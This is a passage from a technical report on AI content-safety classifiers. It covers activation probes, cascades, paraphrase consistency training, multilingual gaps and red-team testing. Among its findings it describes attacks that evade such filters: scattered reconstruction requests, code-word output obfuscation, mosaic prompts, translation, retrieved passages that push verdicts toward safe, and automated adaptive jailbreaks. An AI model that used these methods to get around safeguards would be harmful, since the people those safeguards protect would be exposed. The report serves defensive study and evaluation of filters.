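Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei, Sharma and colleagues describe such a probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's later system. Its basic formula is:

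p(harmful | tokens 1 to t) = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total, called a logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. *Reflex-Guard* uses the same calculation, logistic regression, but applies it to a text embedding instead of the main model's activations. The probe gives a new score at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

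A single odd token can produce a very high logit, and one block is enough to stop the answer. During training, the team therefore averaged the logits over a window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) × the sum of (W·ψ + b) over the last M tokens

They found that averaging logits over M = 16 tokens worked best, and that a much longer window made the probe worse. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, that one token alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of −1.4 gives about 20%. Harmful passages usually produce high logits for many tokens in a row, so their average stays high. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

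Another difficulty is that each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to chemical weapons. An ordinary training loss would treat that paragraph as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. This would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the paragraph, although it should be classified as harmless whatever comes later.

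The solution was to weight the loss by the probe's own scores:

L = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Both sums run over the scored positions in the exchange. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label y. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the averaged logits are −3 in the harmless paragraph and 3 in the weapons passage, each position in the weapons passage counts e⁶, or about 400, times as much. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm would cut off the user's answer.

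The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, all of whom had been left out of the training data. Averaging and weighting each helped, and the two together helped most. The best version used activations from every layer and let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than a small external classifier and nearly as well as one about three times that classifier's size. Its main weakness was flagging more harmless scientific requests.

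A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new main model needs a new probe. A company that can use someone else's model only through an online service can't build one. The main model has to process the request before the probe can score it, though the probe can still block the request before any answer appears.

### Comparing the costs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates how much computation a probe needs on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe has one weight per activation, or 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 376,832 operations per token. A separate language model also needs roughly two operations per parameter, so a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

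The probe adds so little compute because the main model computes the activations anyway. The figure for the separate classifier leaves out some compute that grows with the length of the conversation, so the real gap is somewhat larger.

The same rule gives rough figures for the other designs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists 3.6 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) for the smaller of the company's two policy-reading models.

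| Design | What it reads | Operations per token | To change the policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on embeddings | A 384-number summary of the request | About 66 million | Retrain the small classifier | Harmless wording can dilute a harmful request |
| Fine-tuned guard model, 4 billion parameters | The full text | About 8 billion | Generate new data and retrain | Poor at policies it wasn't trained on |
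| Policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | The full text and the policy | About 7 billion | Edit the policy | Slow, because it also writes out its reasoning |
| Linear probe | The main model's activations | About 377 thousand | Retrain the probe | Needs access to the main model's internals |

The policy-reading model has to process the policy and generate its reasoning as well as read the request, so its slight apparent price advantage over the fine-tuned model may be misleading. With a 100-token request, a 900-token policy and 500 tokens of reasoning, it handles 1,500 tokens, 15 times as many as the request contains. A provider can avoid some of this processing by storing the processed policy and reusing it.

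### From input classifier to exchange classifier

Anthropic's first system had an input classifier that read only the request and an output classifier that read only the answer. Further testing for *Constitutional Classifiers++* revealed two kinds of attack that exploited this separation.

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, ordinary-looking text, such as a codebase, and asks the main model to put them together. Each piece looks harmless to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words. The answer then looks harmless to an output classifier that hasn't seen the question explaining the code words.

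Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first checks the request and then, as the model writes its answer, keeps checking the request and answer together. A request split into scattered pieces is easier to detect once the model starts answering, because the model often begins by reassembling the pieces. The exchange classifier can also interpret any code words defined in the request. The team dropped the output classifier to keep the system simple, so the tests used only the exchange classifier.

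The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the team's standard input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too. In tests by people trying to break the system, attempts led to serious jailbreaks about half as often as before, although the new system's rate is based on only two successful attacks. Compute rose by 50% because a larger model than the old output classifier now read every answer.

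Seeing the answer would also help the classifier with gated features. If Ana asks how to get the March orders out of the table, she could want a SQL query or instructions for a spreadsheet. The classifier can't tell from the request alone which features it uses, but it can if the answer contains SQL. The drawback is that the service has to generate part of an answer before blocking it.

### The cascade

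To reduce compute, Anthropic arranged its classifiers in a cascade. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that takes more compute to run. The first classifier can have a high false positive rate because its flags don't block the user.

In the first version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and sent on roughly 10% of traffic. If the second stage needs one unit of compute to check an exchange, the first stage used an average of 0.33 units per exchange and the second used 0.10, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer second-stage classifier on its own accounted for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

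With the cheap stage using most of the compute, the obvious next step was to make it even cheaper. The final version uses a linear probe there. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these exchanges combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, so a threshold of 0 blocks the exchange. If the classifier gives −3 instead, the score is −0.25 and the exchange goes through. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only if its logit is fairly far from 0. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges end in a refusal.

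Keeping the probe's score at the second stage helps because the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. In the team's experiments, combining the probe's and classifier's scores let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The team chose the best weights for the two scores using the same attacks it tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

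| System | Relative compute |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 |

These figures compare only the compute used by the safeguards, with the first system set to 100. Anthropic's original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. The later system uses 3.5% as much compute as those classifiers, so it adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the company's figure of roughly 1%.

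A cascade can't catch anything its first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of forbidden requests and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Providers therefore set the first threshold low and accept many needless escalations. OpenAI's small classifiers partly avoid this problem by looking only for a subject such as biology, which is probably harder to hide than harmful intent. A similar first stage would suit the SQL gate, where most requests have nothing to do with databases.

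### What theory says about prompt filters

Several papers prove that perfect filtering is impossible under certain assumptions. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way, such as sending the user's files to a stranger, and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way. So if a request can contain any program, no filter can always determine whether that program is permitted.

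The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They point to antivirus software as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. That comparison also suggests that imperfect detection can be useful.

A filter can still avoid every miss if it blocks everything that it can't prove safe. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if no procedure can decide in every case whether a policy permits a model's answer, any guard that blocks every forbidden answer must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The paper argues that a safety assessment should count the harm from blocking those permitted answers. However, the theorem is about possible answers and doesn't estimate how many real users would lose one.

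Glukhov and colleagues' second result concerns filters that read only the answer. They assume the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code and that the user may know how to decode it. Any harmless-looking answer could then encode a harmful one, so a consistent filter must either allow everything or block everything. This result doesn't cover filters that read the request and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. A request that sets up the code may reveal it.

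Their third argument, which applies to almost every filter, is about what they call mosaic prompts, the same idea as Wybitul's decomposition attacks. A user might collect ordinary functions in separate conversations and assemble them into malware, and a filter that reads one conversation at a time cannot detect what the pieces are for.

The argument assumes that the attacker knows which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together. Someone with that knowledge may need little help. In the extreme case, the user learns nothing from a model that outputs single letters, because the user must already know the text to arrange them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend judging the danger case by case. They also recommend computer security measures, including access controls and user monitoring. The problem is milder for the SQL gate, because most pieces of a SQL query are still SQL and the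 filter can block them one by one.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that is weaker than the model it protects. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the main model.
- Its developers can send the main model test prompts, but the filter can't use the model's internals.
- It must let through most innocent requests, which come in many forms.
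- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

Under these assumptions, for some main models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. In a variant where the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, even much more powerful filters fail.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned out to matter. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that was considered theoretical until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise perfect security, but a provider can't use it to estimate how often its own filter will fail. The gap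 in ability is real, however, and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) links many jailbreaks to it.

The assumptions also show where a provider can improve. A linear probe uses the main model's internals, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it, though nobody has proved that probes are secure either. A cascade's second classifier can be slower and more capable because it runs on only a few percent of traffic, but the first stage still has to flag the request. Checking the answer helps when the forbidden content is easy to recognise, as SQL usually is. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can also fail, but in a setting where the harm in an answer is hard to detect.

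Prompt filters can still stop most plain harmful requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a classifier called Jev in front of a language model. The model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73.2%) without the filter and 17 (2.4%) with it. Refusals also rose from 3 to 27 out of 250 harmless prompts in a test set designed to catch excessive caution. A persistent attacker would succeed more often than these fixed prompts did.

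In an announcement of a similar proof, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concludes that developers should keep looking for new attacks and updating their defences, since no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive attack. This favours designs that a provider can change quickly. Editing a written policy can take minutes, and retraining a small guard model takes hours, but a new rule helps only if the filter can recognise how a request has been disguised.

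## Keeping the verdict the same when the wording changes

Most people who get inconsistent verdicts from a filter aren't trying to disguise their requests. Ana words the same request differently from one day to the next, a colleague sends it in Turkish, and another pastes it below a long document. If the request needs SQL and the sender hasn't paid for SQL, the filter should block every version.

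### Measuring label flips

The label flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't. Researchers count it in two ways. The first treats each rewording separately, so a gate that changes its verdict on 10 of 100 rewordings has a flip rate of 10%. The second groups each original with all its rewordings and counts the whole set as flipped if any one of them changes the verdict. If every rewording has an independent probability q of flipping, the flip rate for sets of n rewordings is

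1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 10%, that gives 41% for sets of five and 79% for sets of fifteen, so a per-set figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets.

A flip doesn't show which verdict was right. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes negative flips, where a right verdict becomes wrong, from positive flips, which correct a mistake. A classifier that blocks everything never flips, so the flip rate is useful only alongside the miss rate and the false positive rate.

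A guard's verdict can flip even when the wording stays the same, because a hosted model can give different outputs for identical input. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this with a placebo that changed only the spacing of a request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used as a guard, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo. To correct for this, they subtract each guard's placebo rate from its flip rate.

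### Building and checking a paraphrase set

A developer starts with some requests that should be blocked and some that should be allowed, and asks a language model to rewrite each one. The instructions need to be strict, because a rewrite can remove the harm. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, told GPT-3.5 only to rewrite each comment, then checked 300 rewritten harmful comments by hand and found that 35 were no longer harmful. The model tended to clean up insults, for example by turning "a NASTY WOMAN" into "one fierce woman". A classifier that changes its verdict on that pair may well be right, because the meaning has changed along with the wording.

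Demirkiran and Ernstberger required each rewrite to keep names, quotations, dates and amounts unchanged, and not to add urgency, permission or scope. They used four styles (new vocabulary, terse, wordy and polite, casual) and added a version with typing errors. They also had a person write one paraphrase of each request before seeing the model's. Two models from different companies checked that each rewrite still set the same task. A person then read all 580 rewrites in the original plan, rejected none and repaired one. The researchers froze the set before running any guard on it, so nobody could drop awkward paraphrases later.

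Other rewriting tasks discard more of their rewrites. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, had two independent judges check 285 rewritten prompts and kept 262. The researchers then inspected 50 of those and found no changes in meaning.

For a gate, the judge should check whether two requests get the same verdict under the policy, rather than whether they look similar. Ana's question about getting the March orders out of the table might be about a spreadsheet, so it belongs in a set of SQL requests only if the developer adds that the table is in a database. The SQL joke doesn't belong in that set.

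### How often guard models flip

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) is the most detailed study of label flips. It tested six open guard models on reworded answers from a language model, not reworded user requests. The guards give a safety score where 1 means safe, the reverse of the blocking scores used earlier. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, but with a threshold of 0.5 the guard classifies the second as unsafe.

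The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them and checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted a set of paraphrases as flipped if at least one crossed the threshold, and grouped the sets by the score of the original answer.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
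|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, since a small change in score can cross the threshold. The left-hand column is more worrying because guards passed another version of between 36% and 75% of the texts they confidently judged unsafe. For texts they confidently judged safe, the flip rate was always below 1%.

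The high figures are rough, since values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers fell into the unsafe group. The judge was also unreliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, people agreed with only 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent. Keeping only its most confident acceptances raised that to 92%, but it then found just 6.5% of the true paraphrases. It probably did better in the study, because most candidates there were real attempts at paraphrase, whereas only about a quarter of the pairs in the test counted as equivalent.

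Even so, some of the paper's examples differ slightly in meaning. Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, but the second instruction still allows authorised people in.

### Training on paraphrase sets

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all the paraphrases in a set alike. For each set they computed one target score, p̂, and minimised the average distance from it:

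L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and n is the number of paraphrases. The method needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard's own scores. It adjusts only a small set of added weights and can run on one graphics card.

The difficulty is choosing the target. Suppose the SQL gate reads five versions of Ana's request and gives these invented scores, where 1 means "allow":

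| Ana's wording | Score |
|---|---|
| "Write a SQL query for the March orders." | 0.20 |
| "I need the SQL that pulls the orders from March." | 0.30 |
| "Give me a database query that returns March's orders." | 0.40 |
| "What do I type into the database to list the March orders?" | 0.90 |
| "Which database command shows me everything ordered in March?" | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the gate correctly blocks the first three and wrongly allows the last two. The mean score is 0.55 because the two high scores outweigh the three moderately low ones, so training towards the mean would make the verdicts agree by allowing all five.

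In the study, training on the mean gave the lowest flip rates for ambiguous texts, but it pushed safety scores upwards, and some guards no longer rated any text as confidently unsafe. Training on the median had a similar effect. The scores probably rose because those near 0 can only move up. Scores near 1 can only move down, but the guards rarely changed their verdicts on safe texts, so most of the large movements were upwards.

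The skew-aware target starts by converting each score to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. Ana's five logits are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 2.20 and 2.94. The next step measures whether the scores have a long tail on one side, using Bowley's skewness:

B = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the list, here −0.85, −0.41 and 2.20. That gives B = 0.71, a clear tail of high scores. The method then picks the target:

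- With a tail of high scores, it uses the 25th percentile.
- With a tail of low scores, it uses the 75th percentile.
- With no clear tail, it uses the 40th percentile, slightly on the cautious side.

For Ana's request, the target is the 25th percentile, a score of 0.30. The loss is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.29. With the mean as the target, the loss is (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.30. The losses are almost equal, but the 25th percentile pulls every version towards a block, while the mean pulls every version over the threshold.

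The target follows the majority verdict across the wordings, which may be wrong. If the gate had wrongly allowed four of the five at high scores, training would have removed the one correct block. A provider that knows the right label can avoid this by training every paraphrase towards that label, as Sharma and colleagues did with their generated data. Consistency training is more useful for text that nobody has labelled, such as a sample of live traffic.

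### What the training improved

Averaged over the six guards, the flip rate fell from 52% to 8% for confidently unsafe texts and from 56% to 36% for ambiguous texts, and stayed at about 0.5% for confidently safe texts. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels, rose by an average of about 2.5% in relative terms, or about 1.6 percentage points. Training on the mean or the median lowered accuracy by about 1%.

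The fall from 52% to 8% exaggerates the gain, because training also moves texts between groups. A text that a guard confidently rated unsafe, but whose verdict flipped easily, may now count as ambiguous. Pinneri and Louizos also report flip rates for texts on either side of the 0.5 threshold. The average rate fell from 68% to 45% below the threshold but rose from 1.6% to 2.6% above it, where it increased for five of the six guards.

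If safe texts outnumbered unsafe ones by 19 to 1, then given those averages, the share of all texts with a flip would hardly change, falling from 4.9% to 4.7%. The training could still be worthwhile for a weapons filter, where letting one dangerous request through matters more than blocking a few harmless ones, but the argument is weaker for Ana's SQL gate.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that the guards hadn't seen in training: melodrama, imitation Shakespeare, pirate talk and legal language, which many customers paste in. For confidently unsafe texts, all six guards improved, and the small Llama Guard's flip rate dropped from 85% to 27%. For confidently safe texts, three got worse, including the large Granite Guardian, whose flip rate rose from 19% to 27%. That model also got slightly worse on ambiguous texts.

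A classifier can give the same verdict however a request is worded and still be wrong. The small ShieldGemma's average flip rate fell by 81% after training, the largest fall, but its accuracy was then 49%, about the same as random guessing.

### Consistency and calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its verdicts at 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each:

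ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of verdicts in bin m and n is the total. A guard that is 95% confident in every verdict and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.25. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models on requests and answers, and found that the models tended to be overconfident.

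Calibration and consistency are connected, because if two wordings of the same refusal get scores of 0.98 and 0.41, at least one score is misleading. Pinneri and Louizos found that consistency training reduced the small Llama Guard's calibration error from 0.28 to 0.19 and the large one's from 0.26 to 0.18. ShieldGemma improved less. The paper reports improvements of up to 40%, but the errors it lists give a maximum of 35%.

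Both Granite Guardians were well calibrated to begin with, but training raised the small model's calibration error from 0.05 to 0.09 and the large one's from 0.09 to 0.13. This is probably because a shared target pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which helps an overconfident guard but makes a well-calibrated one too hesitant. Consistent with this, the Granite models afterwards needed a correction that increased their confidence.

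Temperature scaling, the standard way to make that correction, divides every logit by a constant T. This lowers confidence when T is above 1 and raises it when T is below 1. Temperature scaling can't remove a label flip at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing by a positive number never changes a logit's sign. With T = 5, the refusal scores of 0.98 and 0.41 become 0.69 and 0.48, and the guard still passes one and blocks the other.

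Pinneri and Louizos report that scaling cut the large ShieldGemma's flip rate for ambiguous texts from 50% to 3%. They acknowledge that the rate fell because texts moved into or out of the ambiguous group, and that no verdict changed. Scaling can change verdicts at a threshold other than 0.5, but moving the threshold on the original scores would have the same effect.

### From answers to requests

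The loss and the skew-aware target need only a set of paraphrases and their scores, so a provider could apply them to requests unchanged. The flip rates may differ for requests, because the answers in the study were mostly short statements about social groups and the guards had instructions to judge only the answer. Small changes in wording may also matter more in a request. Asking how inspectors detect a forged document is close in wording to asking how to keep them from detecting it, so a paraphrase filter for requests has to be stricter.

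Achara and Chhabra reworded the input to four commercial moderation services. Translating one sentence into German and back changed the share of text flagged by 1 to 6 percentage points, and rewriting by GPT-3.5 changed it by 5 to 32 points. These figures can understate how many verdicts flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 30 of 100 texts changed from unsafe to safe and 20 changed the other way, the share would change by only 10 points. The rewriting also removed the harm from some comments, so part of the change was correct. The services have probably changed since the study.

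Newer guards look much steadier in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study of 19 of them. English rewordings of the user's request flipped the general-purpose guards' verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. Of the four guards built for this job, ShieldAgent had the largest increase, 3.5 points. These figures count each rewording separately and include many easy cases, so they don't contradict the much higher per-set figures for unsafe answers.

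These results probably understate the problem for an input classifier, though. The guards tested check an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email or making a payment, and the request is only part of what they read. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts on all the original steps when the researchers removed the request. A filter that reads only the request can't ignore its wording in this way.

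Verdicts on requests near the policy boundary are probably the most likely to change with the wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave language models five paraphrases of each dual-use prompt, and 25% of the sets of paraphrases produced a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. The test covered the models themselves, without a filter, but an input classifier has to make the same distinction.

Combining different kinds of check can help. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes an input filter that first compares a request with known attacks and then looks for the strategy behind it. The researchers replaced words in 1,440 requests with synonyms, stopping when a request no longer resembled the known attacks or after 20 rounds. After the rewording, 16.1% of the requests got past the comparison, but only 3.3% got past the whole filter, down from 6.9% before. The rewording may have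 damaged the attacks themselves, and it targeted only the first check, so this isn't evidence that the filter would withstand someone trying to beat both.

### Other languages

Translation flipped more verdicts than English rewording did in every guard that Demirkiran and Ernstberger found sensitive. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average increase over the placebo was 1.5 points in French, 3.1 in Turkish and 4.4 in Amharic. The strongest commercial models moved by about a point at most.

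Translation had large effects on particular requests that the averages don't show. One guard blocked 12% of an agent's steps when a user asked in English for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, and 92% when the same request was in Turkish. After translation, larger open guards tended to block more harmless actions, while the guards that missed more attacks all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. None of the researchers reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on model judges and translations back into English to check those versions.

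Guards that judge the text itself can do much worse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, gave three guard models hate-speech test cases as if they were user requests. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 9% of English statements that expressed hate without slurs or insults, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. The 0.6-billion-parameter version missed 50% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem. The guards were built to screen requests to chatbots under a broad policy, so a test of hate speech alone doesn't quite match their intended use.

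A stricter setting can catch many of the missed prompts, but it doesn't help much if the classifier can't tell harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which a provider can treat as safe or unsafe. On RTP-LX, a difficult multilingual test, *SingGuard* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model caught 35% of harmful prompts under the lenient reading and 83% under the strict one. But when Sabadin and colleagues tried the strict reading on the smaller model, it flagged 78% to 85% of harmless look-alikes in ten of their eleven languages.

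Protection is not always weaker in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied the main models' own refusals and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in these languages. A provider has to measure both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones in each language it serves.

Checking whether a filter works equally well across languages takes a lot of data. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points through chance alone. Detecting one language whose true error rate is 10 points higher takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These case counts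 apply separately to harmful and harmless requests.

### Text around the request

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents related to a request and adds them to the prompt. The request stays the same, but the filter may now read several pages of other text. She et al. added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the verdicts of five filters with and without the passages.

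The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. On average, 72% of these flips were negative, meaning the guard let through a request it had previously flagged correctly. Llama Guard 4 flipped most often, and about 90% of its flips were negative. A single passage was enough to cause much of the effect, and randomly chosen passages also caused flips.

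On 1,569 harmless requests chosen to provoke needless blocks, the guards changed their verdicts about 14% of the time, but only a third of those flips were negative. In both tests, the passages mostly shifted verdicts towards "safe". She and colleagues suggest that guards associate encyclopedic text with harmless content, or default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. The same shift leads guards to label harmful requests safe, so the corrections on harmless requests are not a sign of better judgement.

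Two simple remedies did little. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer reduced its flip rate by about half a percentage point. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in three of the five but raised the share of negative flips in four.

A provider could instead check the user's own words and the full prompt separately, and block the request if either check flags something. Harmless passages could then no longer hide a request that the filter would otherwise catch. However, the provider would also block harmless requests that are wrongly flagged on their own but cleared when the filter sees the full prompt, and running both checks would require more computation. She et al. did not test this arrangement. Checking only the user's words would require less computation, but it would miss forbidden instructions inside a file or a web page.

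The SQL gate faces the same problem whenever Ana pastes in an email thread and asks for a query at the end. To test it, the developer can place each request from the paraphrase set below several ordinary threads and check that the verdict stays the same. The threads shouldn't contain their own requests for SQL, because then a changed verdict might be correct.

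## Testing against people who disguise their requests

Someone who wants a forbidden answer looks at each block, changes the request and tries again. Ana's rewording is different because she does it for her own convenience, not in response to the filter. If a developer tests a filter on a fixed list of requests, the result applies only to people who give up after one attempt.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the open guard model Qwen3Guard on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. It caught 98.2% of the requests as written. They then let an automated attacker try up to 60 times to disguise each request, using the guard's verdicts to choose what to try next. The attacker got 99.7% of the requests through. GPT-4o checked that each successful version was still a request for the same thing.

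Repeated attempts alone don't explain this. If each attempt had the same 1.8% chance of passing as an undisguised request, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts would be 1 − 0.982⁶⁰ = 66%. The attacker needed 2.7 attempts on average, which implies a success rate of about 37% per attempt, roughly 20 times the guard's miss rate on the fixed set.

Scores on a fixed set of attacks also tend to rise over time because developers train on the attacks that got through. The filter then blocks more of those attacks, even if new ones work as well as before.

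### Four levels of test

The easiest test is to replay stored attacks, which are disguised requests the developer collected earlier. This is fast and repeatable, so it suits comparisons between versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure refusals by the main model, but a developer can test an input classifier the same way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also replays jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they still fail.

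A harder test uses transferred attacks, which were developed against a different model. These may be new to the filter, and the threat is realistic because people copy published jailbreaks. But nobody has tuned the attacks to this filter, so the test probably understates what a determined attacker could do.

In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the filter being tested responds and adjusts. Automated attackers can do this at great scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports over 700,000 GPU hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single GPU. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

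The most demanding test uses a paid human red team, people hired or offered rewards to break the system. They can invent kinds of disguise that the designers of an automated attacker never thought of. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, pay and time, so two campaigns are hard to compare.

A provider doesn't need every level of testing for every gate. Automated adaptive attacks are probably enough for the SQL gate, because a customer like Ana could buy SQL access for less than it would cost her to spend days breaking the filter. A weapons filter needs testing by humans as well as automated attacks.

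### The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran human red-teaming campaigns against four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. Participants had to find a single strategy that would get a guarded Claude model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across the campaigns.

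Language models graded the answers against a rubric listing the key information that a detailed answer should contain. The team wrote the rubric using answers that a model without safeguards gave to the same questions. An attacker's answer passed if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of the eight questions.

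Grading the detail matters because disguise can make the main model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both attacks scattered the request through other text and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. An attacker can get past the filter and still receive a poor answer, but the researchers warn that people can probably find disguises that do less damage.

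| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
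| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

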